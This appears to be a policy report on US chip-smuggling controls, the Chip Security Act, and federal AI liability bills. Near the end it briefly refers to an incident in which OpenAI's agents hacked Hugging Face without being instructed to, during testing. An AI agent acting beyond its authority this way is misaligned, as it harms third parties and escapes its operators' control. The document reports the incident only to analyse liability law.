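The United States bans the sale of its best AI chips to China, and smugglers get around the ban through third countries. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, described the usual method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. Shipments can range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

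Nobody knows how many chips are smuggled into China. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* cites an estimate of 140,000 in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. The *Financial Times* found that about $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips entered China over three months. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the nonprofit C4ADS identified only $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips on Southeast Asian smuggling routes between 2022 and 2025. Investigators can document only a small part of a secret trade, so this doesn't refute the higher figures, but it does mean that they are largely estimates.

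A prosecution announced in March 2026 gives a better idea of the possible scale. The Justice Department charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. Prosecutors say an intermediary company bought about $2.5 billion in servers in 2024 and 2025, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). About $510 million of the servers allegedly went to China through Taiwan and Southeast Asia, in unmarked boxes, within a few weeks in spring 2025. Prosecutors also allege that the smugglers used replica servers to fool inspectors. These are accusations, and some supporters of the Chip Security Act have wrongly treated the whole $2.5 billion as smuggled.

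### Locating a chip by timing its answer

Satellite navigation works poorly for locating these chips because its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through data center walls. The leading alternative measures how long a chip takes to answer a message, and it relies on modern AI chips' ability to prove their identity with a secret cryptographic key.

1. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
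2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature. A valid signature shows that this particular chip answered, and the new number shows that nobody replayed an old answer.
4. The landmark works out the greatest distance the messages could have traveled in that time.

Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond. The message has to go to the chip and back, so the chip can be no farther away than a signal travels in half the round-trip time. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × 5 = 1,000 km away.

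Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip is meant to be in a Malaysian data center 300 km away. The nearest point on China's Hainan Island is roughly 1,900 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 19 milliseconds to respond. A 10-millisecond response rules out China, but it doesn't prove that the chip is in the right data center, or even in Malaysia.

The real distance is usually much shorter than the limit because cables take detours, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to sign. Dorsey (2026) points out in the Heritage Foundation article *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that smugglers can add more delay but can't make the signal travel faster. Added delay therefore makes it look as if the chip could be farther away, not nearer. If the answer took 25 milliseconds, the limit would be 2,500 km, which includes part of China. That would be grounds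 for another test, but a congested network could produce the same result.

The 200 km figure assumes that the messages travel through ordinary fiber. Radio signals move through air about one and a half times as fast, so a cautious regulator would assume 300 km per millisecond. The 10-millisecond answer would then put the chip within 1,500 km, which still excludes Hainan.

Stolen keys are a more serious problem. A smuggler without the key could place a computer next to the landmark, but the computer would have to forward every challenge to the real chip in China and wait for the signature. With the key, the computer could sign the answer itself, and the chip would appear to be in Singapore. The method therefore can't be more secure than the chip's key storage.

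The landmarks also have to be close enough to the chips. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need an answer within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule out China, and ordinary network delays could easily exceed that. IAPS estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the higher figure is a tiny fraction of the estimated value of the smuggled chips. A demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used rented Google servers, so the system might not need many new ones.

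A smuggler can also disconnect the chip. The landmark then gets no answer, and by the time anyone investigates, the chip may already be running in China. Timing therefore can't physically stop smuggling, but it can alert the authorities early and give them a reason to refuse more chips to a buyer whose last shipment stopped responding.

### Sending inspectors instead

Inspectors can visit a data center and count the chips. This works for secure facilities with no internet connection and for chips that can't sign messages. But visits take staff and travel, and the chips can be moved the day after an inspection. If the allegations in the March 2026 case are true, inspectors who only look at the equipment can also mistake replicas for real equipment.

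Inspections and timed network checks work better together. An inspector could have each chip sign a random number on the spot, which a replica could not do, and the timed checks could cover the months between visits. This matters because the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, is short of staff. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Chip Security Act to create work for only about ten more employees there.

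### The Chip Security Act as introduced

Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the Senate bill in May 2025. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, and six others. Foster is a physicist who has worked on chip design, which gave some credibility to his claim that the technology was ready. By spring 2026, 17 Republicans and 13 Democrats in the House supported the bill, according to Legis1, a legislative tracking service.

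The introduced text in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025) covers advanced chips, and computers that contain them, in certain categories of the government's export control list. The Commerce Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to require that every covered product have a location verification mechanism before it is exported, moved from one foreign country to another, or transferred within a country. The mechanism could use any technology that is "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment.

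Companies with an export license or other authorization would have to report promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or had been the target of tampering. This duty is weak because it covers only what a company learns, and the bill doesn't specify how hard the company must look. The location checks would make it harder for companies to remain unaware of problems. The Secretary could also keep a register of every exported chip, with its location and current user.

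Within a year, the Secretary would have to study whether chips needed further security features. The study would cover protection against tampering, "workload verification" (checking what kind of computation a chip is doing), and ways to change how an illegally acquired chip works. If the Secretary considered any of these features appropriate, chipmakers would have two years from the end of the study to add them.

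Workload verification could be the most useful feature for people worried about frontier AI, because a system that reliably recognized large training runs could help enforce limits on AI development. It would also reveal much more about what customers were doing than location checks, which show only where a chip is.

### What the committee changed

The House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the bill on 26 March 2026, about a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges. Its chairman, Brian Mast, argued that the country needed confidence that exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military", according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Huizenga said the bill had benefited from technical help from the administration and comments from industry. The committee approved his substitute 42 to 0.

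The Congressional Budget Office describes two important differences between the approved version and the introduced bill. The approved version would let exporters use on-site audits or legal attestations as well as location trackers, so a chip might not need any tracking technology. This makes compliance easier for exporters. It would also let the Commerce Department demand information from companies that make, sell or transfer advanced chips but don't need a license, which helps investigators follow a chip through several owners. The introduced bill applied that power only to companies with a license or other authorization.

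Two other texts show how the bill was developing before and after the vote. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) is a substitute drafted in July 2025. Huizenga wrote the second text, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), for the defense bill in June 2026. The approved text may differ from both, but it probably included the provisions they share.

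| | Introduced bill, May 2025 | Draft substitute, July 2025 | Defense bill amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days | One year | One year, with a report after 210 days and proposed rules after 270 |
| What exporters must verify | The chip's location | The chip's location | That the chip hasn't illegally gone to a country of concern |
| Methods | Any suitable software, hardware or physical mechanism | Audits, certifications, timed messages and others | Much the same list, alone or in combination |
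| Products | Advanced chips and computers on the export control list | Same, but the Secretary may limit them to AI data center products | Data center products only |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Mandatory | Mandatory | At the Secretary's discretion |
| Waiver | None | Seven days' notice to Congress | 30 days' notice to Congress |

The bill as introduced would require the checks within 180 days of enactment, and the later versions within one year. Some critics called 180 days unrealistic because major changes to chip designs take two to three years. That objection is weaker for a check that needs only new software. IAPS thought chipmakers might have a software version ready in as little as six months.

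The change in what exporters must verify matters more than the extra months. A timed response that places a chip within 1,000 km of Singapore shows that the chip isn't in China. That would satisfy the June 2026 amendment, though it might not satisfy a rule that required proof of the chip's location. However, the amendment's standard would not detect a chip's move from an approved Malaysian company to an unapproved one next door, even if the new owner rented the chip to a Chinese developer.

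The amendment also helps large American cloud companies. A company that ran its own data center abroad could periodically certify that all its chips were accounted for, if it kept secure control of their operation, repair and disposal. This is reasonable, since such a company is unlikely to smuggle its own servers to China. But certification relies on the company's own reporting, so the Commerce Department would still need occasional inspections to catch mistakes or dishonest staff.

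Industry also won a clause on kill switches, which let someone disable a chip remotely. The June amendment states that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a kill switch or physical changes to hardware for location checks. The clause doesn't forbid the Secretary from requiring a kill switch, so the Secretary could look for authority to do so in another law. The amendment also drops the introduced bill's instruction to study workload verification and ways of altering smuggled chips.

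### The case for the Act, and the industry's objections

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund bases its case almost entirely on rivalry with China. It argues that American chips help the Chinese military and that the United States leads in AI partly because it has more computing power. According to the fund, the United States has 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China has 15 percent. The fund says little about loss of control or the other dangers that concern safety groups most, probably because lawmakers who doubt those dangers can still vote for measures to curb chip smuggling.

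The fund also argues that the Act would increase legal exports. At present, officials must either restrict sales to countries such as Malaysia or accept that some chips will end up in China. If sellers could show that chips stayed where they were authorized to be, officials could safely approve more sales. This is plausible, but the bill does not guarantee it, because the introduced text and the June amendment only require the Commerce Secretary to recommend looser controls if they seem justified.

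This approach won conservative support. The Heritage Foundation published Dorsey's article in favor of the bill, and FDD Action, a national security group, endorsed it in *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026). In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House called for the government to explore location verification. But the administration had not endorsed the bill by November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

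Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, disagreed and called smuggling to China "just a fact". Later prosecutions made Huang's claim hard to defend. The industry's objections to the bill deserve more attention than his denial.

Trade groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2025, calling the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asking for a full review of technical feasibility before Congress passed a law. Supporters could reply that Nvidia's chips already had the necessary keys and had passed a demonstration. IAPS researchers thought the software update might cost less than $1 million. This evidence comes from supporters, and a demonstration with cooperative users doesn't show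 how well a system would work against smugglers. Still, it is hard to argue that the basic technology doesn't exist. The June 2026 amendment partly meets industry's request for a review, since it requires an assessment and public consultation before the final rule.

Nvidia also warned about security. After Chinese authorities questioned whether its chips contained tracking or shutdown features, the company said they had no kill switches or backdoors (hidden access that an attacker could exploit). A timed check needs neither, and it can confirm a chip's location without revealing the customer's data. But any new software can contain flaws, and the introduced bill ordered a study of ways to alter smuggled chips, so a foreign customer could reasonably have seen location checks as a first step toward remote control. Dropping that part of the study was therefore a useful concession to customers,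 though it also gave up a possible way to make smuggled chips worthless.

The objection about lost sales is harder to settle. If foreign governments distrust American chips, they may buy from China's Huawei, and the United States would lose both the sale and any chance to monitor the chip. The Action Fund answers that Huawei can make only about 200,000 AI chips a year, while annual Chinese demand for a single Nvidia model was an estimated 1.8 million. This answer is strong for now but will weaken as China builds more factories. The amendment would let the Secretary waive the rules if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and if other export controls could not deal with competition from foreign chips. The Secretary would have to explain the waiver to Congress 30 days in advance, but Congress would not vote on it.

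Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, argued in Transformer in 2025 that location checks make sense only if the government wants to restrict China's access to chips, and he doubted that it would for much longer. The Trump administration later allowed case-by-case sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, though not of the newer Blackwell chips. China has no reason to smuggle chips it can buy legally, so looser export rules would make the Act less useful.

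Lobbying was heavy on all sides. Legis1 lists Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Google and the US Chamber of Commerce among the organizations active on the bill, along with the Action Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI Action, and counts 31 lobbying firms. The trade groups' letter suggests that the bill had provoked considerable corporate opposition, although Legis1 concludes that it had not provoked much.

### Nvidia's own tracking requirement

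Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Eastland reported that the software can track the location of chips for US government audits. Three days after the announcement, Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee, and the committee's chairman cleared the Chip Security Act for the final defense bill the same day.

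Nvidia had introduced the software in 2025 as a voluntary tool for managing data centers. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that this made it nearly useless against smuggling, because operators could decline to install it. In early November 2026 Nvidia reportedly began requiring new cloud partners in Southeast Asia to use it, and the later announcement extended the rule to neoclouds everywhere outside the United States.

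This undercuts the argument that tracking is infeasible, since Nvidia probably would not require customers to use software it thought could not work. But the program has large gaps. It covered a little over 100,000 chips when it was announced, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Smugglers may have taken more than that to China in 2024 alone. Nvidia promised physical inspections after delivery but named no penalty for customers who refuse to cooperate. It also gave no date for the requirement to take effect, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The software can cryptographically confirm the identity of chips from Nvidia's two latest generations, but not the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

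A company that polices its own customers also has a conflict of interest. Megaspeed, a Singapore firm, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware and has been under investigation in the United States and Singapore for suspected diversion, which it denies. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang defended his company's dealings with Megaspeed and said his staff had "counted every one" of its chips. He may be right, but the government shouldn't have to rely on the seller to find out. A law would also bind Nvidia's competitors and remain in force if Nvidia changed its mind.

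Neither Nvidia's software nor the Chip Security Act would stop a Chinese company from renting a chip that stays in Malaysia. In November 2026, the Commerce Department addressed part of this problem with rules on remote access to computing power.

### Paying people to report smuggling

Senators Mike Rounds (R-SD) and Mark Warner (D-VA) introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act (S. 1473) in April 2025, a month before the Chip Security Act. Their bill takes a simpler approach and would pay people who report illegal exports, including workers at warehouses, shipping firms and data centers who might notice missing servers.

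The Bureau of Industry and Security would set up a secure website for whistleblower reports. If it found a report credible, it would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days and update the whistleblower every 30 days. A whistleblower whose original information led to a fine could receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). The bill would also protect whistleblowers' confidentiality and forbid retaliation against them. Known terrorists and criminals could not collect a reward, nor could federal employees who found the information as part of their job.

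The program would need no new appropriation, because fines would pay for the rewards and the running costs. But a reward depends on collecting a fine, and the shell companies that smuggle chips tend to vanish with their money. Informants would therefore have much more reason to report an established server maker or distributor than a front company in Malaysia. Reports on established companies may be more useful anyway, since smugglers need someone to sell them the chips. The deadline for investigations could also become a burden if large rewards attracted thousands of weak tips, because the bureau would first have to identify the credible ones.

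On 20 May 2026 the Senate discharged the bill from the Banking Committee, amended it and passed it by unanimous consent, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The bill requires nothing of chipmakers that obey the law, which may explain why no senator objected. The House would have to pass the same text before 3 January 2027, and by early December there was no sign that it had voted.

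## Liability bills: from the RISE Act to the AI LEAD Act

Unlike licensing, liability law lets a company decide when to release a model. If the model hurts people, a court can later order the company to compensate them, and the prospect of paying is supposed to make the company careful beforehand. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, wanted to protect some developers from such lawsuits, while Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, wanted to make the lawsuits easier to win.

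### What the threat of a lawsuit can do

To prove that a company was negligent, an injured person generally has to show that it owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused an injury the law recognizes, according to *Panel* (Keith, 2026), a report on a discussion of AI agents at the Congressional Internet Caucus.

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its defective product causes even if it took every possible care. A product has a design defect if its design makes it unreasonably dangerous, which the injured person often proves by pointing to a safer design the company could have used. Failure to warn means the company left out instructions or warnings that would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

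Under a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a developer could spend $2 million a year on monitoring that would cut the yearly chance of a $200 million accident from 3 percent to 1 percent. Expected harm, which is the probability multiplied by the damage, would fall from $6 million to $2 million a year. Skipping the monitoring would be negligent because it costs $2 million and would prevent $4 million of expected harm.

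A company that expects to pay for every accident will buy the monitoring. But if victims sue and win only 40 percent of the time, the monitoring saves the company just $1.6 million, which is less than it costs. Making lawsuits easier to win can restore the company's incentive to buy it.

Liability gives companies too little reason to prevent the largest disasters. Suppose a $1 billion precaution would cut the yearly chance of a $500 billion catastrophe from 0.5 percent to 0.1 percent. That prevents $2 billion of expected harm, so the precaution is worth its cost. But a company worth $100 billion can't lose more than that, whatever the court awards. The precaution lowers the company's own expected loss by only 0.4 percent of $100 billion, or $400 million, so the company is $600 million better off without it. Strict liability doesn't solve this problem, because the company would still run out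 of money.

Compulsory insurance might help. Keith reports that the panel discussed a system modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law that requires nuclear plant operators to carry insurance and share the cost of a large accident. An insurer with its own money at stake would have a reason to inspect developers. But insurers can't pay unlimited sums either, and they have no history of AI catastrophes on which to base premiums. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed awarding extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been disasters, while the company can still pay. The RISE Act and the AI LEAD Act include neither idea.

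### The Section 230 bill of 2023

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, S. 1993, in June 2023, three months before their licensing framework. Section 230 may not protect a chatbot's developer even without the bill, because a chatbot composes its own answers instead of displaying users' posts. The bill would have settled the question by removing the protection whenever the conduct at issue involved a service using or providing generative AI.

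This would not have created any new right to sue, so an injured person would still have needed a claim under another law, such as state negligence or defamation law. The wording might also have affected ordinary websites. For example, a social network that used AI to summarize a user's libelous post could have lost its protection in a lawsuit over the summary.

In December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent. Ted Cruz objected, and the bill died with the 118th Congress.

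### The RISE Act: immunity in exchange for disclosure

Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, S. 2081, on 12 June 2025. The bill offers AI developers a safe harbor, meaning legal protection that a company earns by meeting certain conditions, including transparency. A developer could instead withhold information and accept the ordinary risk of lawsuits. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) called it the first stand-alone bill to pair a liability shield for developers with a transparency mandate, although disclosure is optional.

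The protection would apply only when a "learned professional", such as a doctor, lawyer or engineer, uses an AI product in work for a client. The professional must hold a license or something similar, owe clients a duty of care, and exercise independent judgment. The developer would then be immune from civil liability for the product's errors, which include false or misleading output and failure at a task the product should be able to do.

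Under the text of the U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025), a developer would have to provide three things to earn this immunity:

- **A model card**, a public document on the product's training data sources, test methods and results, intended uses, limitations, and safeguards. It would have to be at least as rigorous as those of other companies in the industry.
- **A model specification**, containing the developer's standing instructions to the model. This covers the hidden text that the model receives before a user's question, any "constitution" used in training, and the guidance given to people who rate the model's answers.
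- **Documentation for professionals** on the product's known limitations, the ways it fails, and the work it is suited to.

The developer could black out parts of the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. The bill names no official to check those justifications, so a court would probably examine them only after someone had been hurt and challenged the developer's immunity.

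The immunity covers ordinary carelessness, so a developer that skipped the $2 million monitoring in the example above might owe nothing if a doctor was using the product. It does not cover recklessness or willful misconduct, and state-law claims for fraud or knowing misrepresentation would also survive.

A developer has 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new way the product fails. A developer that misses the deadline loses its immunity only if the missing update causes harm after the deadline. A company could therefore discover a dangerous flaw, say nothing for four weeks and keep its immunity, unless a court considered the silence reckless.

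The bill's effective date was 1 December 2025. If Congress passed the bill now without changing that date, the immunity would also cover errors that had already happened.

### The AI LEAD Act: a federal right to sue

Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, S. 2937, on 29 September 2025, the same day as Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill. Durbin and Hawley presented their bill largely as a way to protect children. In his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car, for which parents can sue the maker. Durbin said that "Big Tech's time to police itself is over", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*.

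The Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) sets no compute threshold and defines an AI system so broadly that it might include tax software. It covers physical injury, property damage, financial loss, reputational harm, and severe emotional distress.

An injured person could win against a developer on any of four grounds:

1. The developer was careless in designing the system.
2. The developer was careless about instructions or warnings.
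3. The system did not live up to a specific promise the developer made about it.
4. The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when people used it, or misused it in a foreseeable way. This is strict liability, so the developer's care is no defense.

"Design" includes the choice of training data, testing, and "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the system. Developers of frontier models often discover what a model can do only after training it. Under this definition, a developer could not escape a claim merely by showing that nobody had programmed the dangerous ability.

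For a design claim, the injured person would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill ties this requirement to the first ground, carelessness, and leaves unclear whether it also applies to someone suing under strict liability. A committee would need to resolve this, since the answer could decide many cases. A developer would be liable for failing to warn only of risks it knew about or should have foreseen, and would not have to warn users of obvious ones. The bill presumes that a risk is not obvious to anyone under 18.

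A system that broke an applicable safety law would automatically be defective with respect to the dangers the law addressed. Obeying the law would help the developer's case but would not guarantee a win.

#### Deployers, contracts and foreign developers

A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. Otherwise, a court would have to dismiss the deployer on request, as long as the developer was a party to the case and could pay.

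If the developer was bankrupt or beyond the reach of American courts, the deployer could have to pay in its place. An American startup that built its product on a Chinese model would take on the legal risk of a model it did not make. It could seek reimbursement from the developer but probably wouldn't recover much. The rule gives startups a reason to choose suppliers that can pay, which favors the largest American companies.

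Before offering a system in the United States, foreign developers would have to name an agent there who could accept legal papers. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop developers without an agent from offering their systems. This would work against a company with American customers to lose, but not against an open model that people had already downloaded.

Under the AI LEAD Act, contracts could not waive the rights the bill creates or unreasonably limit a company's liability. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes one large AI provider whose commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Under the bill, the provider probably could not use that clause to avoid paying for a defect in its own system.

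The bill would let the U.S. Attorney General, state attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals sue in federal court. Only the U.S. Attorney General could seek civil penalties, and the bill does not set their size. It does not list companies among those who may sue, even though its headings refer to harm to businesses. Hugging Face might therefore have had to wait for an attorney general to sue OpenAI, or rely on other laws.

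People would have four years to sue after they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. For children, the four years would start at age 18. The bill would override state law only where the two conflicted, and states could adopt stronger protections.

### One overdose under both bills

Suppose a hospital doctor uses an AI program to calculate a drug dose for a six-year-old. The program reads the child's weight in pounds as kilograms and recommends 2.2 times the right dose. The doctor does not notice the error, and the child suffers kidney damage that will cost $3 million to treat over the child's lifetime.

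Under the RISE Act, the developer would owe nothing if it had published the required documents and merely been careless. The child's family could sue the doctor for malpractice. The bill gives immunity from civil liability in general, so the doctor's insurer probably could not recover any of the $3 million from the developer.

Under the AI LEAD Act, the family could sue the developer directly. They could argue that a reasonable alternative design would have prompted for the unit of weight, or rejected a weight implausible for a six-year-old. A warning in the manual would help the developer against a failure-to-warn claim but would not excuse the design. The hospital could ask the court to dismiss it from the federal claim, while the doctor would probably still face a malpractice claim under state law. If the family did not sue, the child could do so until age 22.

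Small changes to the facts matter more under the RISE Act. In the table, the developer discovers the error on 1 March 2027, so it has until 31 March to update the documents.

| What happens | RISE Act | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|
| The overdose occurs on 20 March, before any update | Developer still immune unless it was reckless | Family can sue the developer |
| The overdose occurs on 10 April, still with no update | Developer loses immunity if the missing update caused the injury | Family can sue the developer |
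| The developer is bankrupt | No change; the family can sue the doctor | Hospital may have to pay in the developer's place |
| A parent uses the program at home | No immunity | Family can sue the developer |

If the developer lost its immunity under the RISE Act, the family would still have to prove their case under ordinary state law. If Congress passed both bills as written, the RISE Act's immunity would probably also defeat the family's claim under the AI LEAD Act, because the RISE Act has no exception for federal claims.

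Neither bill would do much about the example from earlier sections, a model that might help someone make a dangerous virus. The RISE Act would apply only if a licensed professional was using the model for a client. The AI LEAD Act covers foreseeable misuse, so victims of an epidemic could sue, but they would have to prove that the model's help caused the epidemic. Even if they succeeded, the damages could easily exceed the company's assets.

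### What safety groups are known to have supported

The clearest evidence of safety-group support is for the RISE Act. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, said in June 2025 that his nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, had advised Lummis's office on the draft and tentatively endorsed the bill. He liked its transparency provisions but worried that companies could opt out, redact too much, or leave the public uninformed for 30 days during a crisis. The bill's text supports his worries about opting out and the 30-day delay. Its rule on trade secrets limits excessive redaction, but only if somebody challenges the omissions.

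The positions of the six safety groups introduced at the start have not been established for either bill. The AI LEAD Act's text and list of cosponsors don't show which outside groups supported it, and its aims are weak evidence of who did. A group worried about catastrophe might welcome a new right to sue, or it might think lawsuits useless against disasters too large for any company to pay for and prefer to focus on testing before release.

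The same caution applies to the liability bills of 2026. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, testified on 30 September at Hawley's hearing on rogue AI agents. He asked for more public information about models' abilities, safeguards and incidents (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). He was arguing for disclosure, so his testimony should not be counted as support for Hawley's bill.

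### The arguments over who should pay

Lummis denied that the RISE Act would give AI companies "blanket immunity". In her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), she argued that professionals already have a duty to check their tools and stand behind their advice, and that disclosure would help them do it. She is right that the immunity is limited, but a doctor who checks a dose still can't redesign the program that calculated it. If the developer could prevent the error for every hospital, making each doctor responsible for catching it is an inefficient way to protect patients. The disclosures would be most useful where professionals have the time and knowledge to act on them.

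Opponents of the AI LEAD Act have a good argument that it is unfair, because it would apply to any lawsuit filed after enactment, even if the harm and the conduct that caused it came earlier. *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, says this could raise due process concerns. Supporters can answer that people harmed by a chatbot in 2024 need compensation as much as later victims, and that companies already had a duty of care under state law. This answer works better for negligence than for strict liability, under which a company might have to pay for past harm that was not its fault and that it can no longer prevent. Since no law can deter past conduct, Congress could drop the provision without weakening the bill's effect on future models.

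Some lawyers doubt that AI needs new liability law. Aaron Rieke, a former official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told the panel that existing law, including the FTC's power over unfair and deceptive practices, offered a starting point. "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company," he said. But the panelists also saw cases that existing law handles poorly, such as open models that several people have modified. In such cases, the AI LEAD Act would protect the original developer from strict liability for harm caused solely by someone else's substantial modification.

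Republican senators worried more about China, and at Hawley's hearing Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa stressed the need to stay competitive. *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), published by the conservative site RedState, argued more fully against liability. It said heavy penalties would slow American developers, and compared liability for hacking by AI to making a car company pay because robbers used its car to get away.

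The comparison is fair when a person tells an AI system to commit a crime. It doesn't fit the Hugging Face attack well, because no one had told OpenAI's agents to break in. A closer comparison would be a car that drove itself to the bank and robbed it during the manufacturer's tests.

### Two bills that stayed in committee

The Senate sent the RISE Act to the Commerce Committee and the AI LEAD Act to the Judiciary Committee. In June 2026 Steptoe still listed both as introduced, and BillTrack50 showed no action on the AI LEAD Act after its referral. By early December there was no sign that either committee had marked up its bill.

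According to the May listing of PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, Peter Welch, the Vermont Democrat, and Angus King, the Maine independent, signed on to the AI LEAD Act in March 2026, and Marsha Blackburn followed a day later. Its August listing omitted Blackburn, so she may have withdrawn or the list may have been wrong.

On 18 March, the day before she is listed as joining, Blackburn published a nearly 300-page draft called the Trump America AI Act. *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (Stone, 2026) describes liability rules very close to those in the AI LEAD Act, including strict liability, the "manifestly unreasonable" test and the treatment of deployers. The draft would also repeal Section 230 after two years. Including the liability rules in a larger proposal on federal and state AI law could win them more attention but also more opponents.

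Durbin and Lummis are both retiring from the Senate in January 2027, so their bills will continue only if other members reintroduce them. Hawley is the obvious candidate to reintroduce the AI LEAD Act, though by autumn 2026 he was working on a narrower bill.

### Liability for AI agents

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It would make the companies behind AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, as Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. The bill builds on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

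MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* explains that the bill would make an operator liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask courts to stop either one.

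In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was both the developer and the operator. The case would probably depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable, which under Judge Hand's comparison means weighing the cost of better isolating the agents against the expected harm this would have prevented. Because liability would depend on what the company knew and did, the bill might cover an unreleased model that Hawley's own testing bill would let a company keep using internally.

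The criminal penalties are harder to justify than the civil ones. Murphy said executives must develop AI responsibly "or face prison time". Criminal law generally requires a guilty state of mind, and the panelists Keith covered warned against assuming that a developer has one just because its agent broke the law. The "had reason to know" standard is close to ordinary negligence, which is a low standard for sending someone to prison. But the threat of prison could deter executives whose company could never pay for the damage.

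A small business that rents an agent could be an operator under the bill and also be solely responsible, under its contract, for the agent's mistakes. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley told the hearing that liability would make AI companies more careful about how they train their agents. That effect would be weaker if developers could pass the cost of liability to customers who had no control over the training.

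Hawley's position put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, as Roll Call noted in *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). President Trump had rejected new rules for AI and preferred voluntary commitments, including the safety accord he signed with six technology executives the day before the hearing. RedState thought the bill was unlikely to advance so late in the Congress.

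On 7 October Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A third party is one that has no contract with the developer, such as a hospital whose records another company's AI agent has stolen. Grande (2026) also described the proposal as draft legislation in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, so it was at an earlier stage than the AI LEAD Act.

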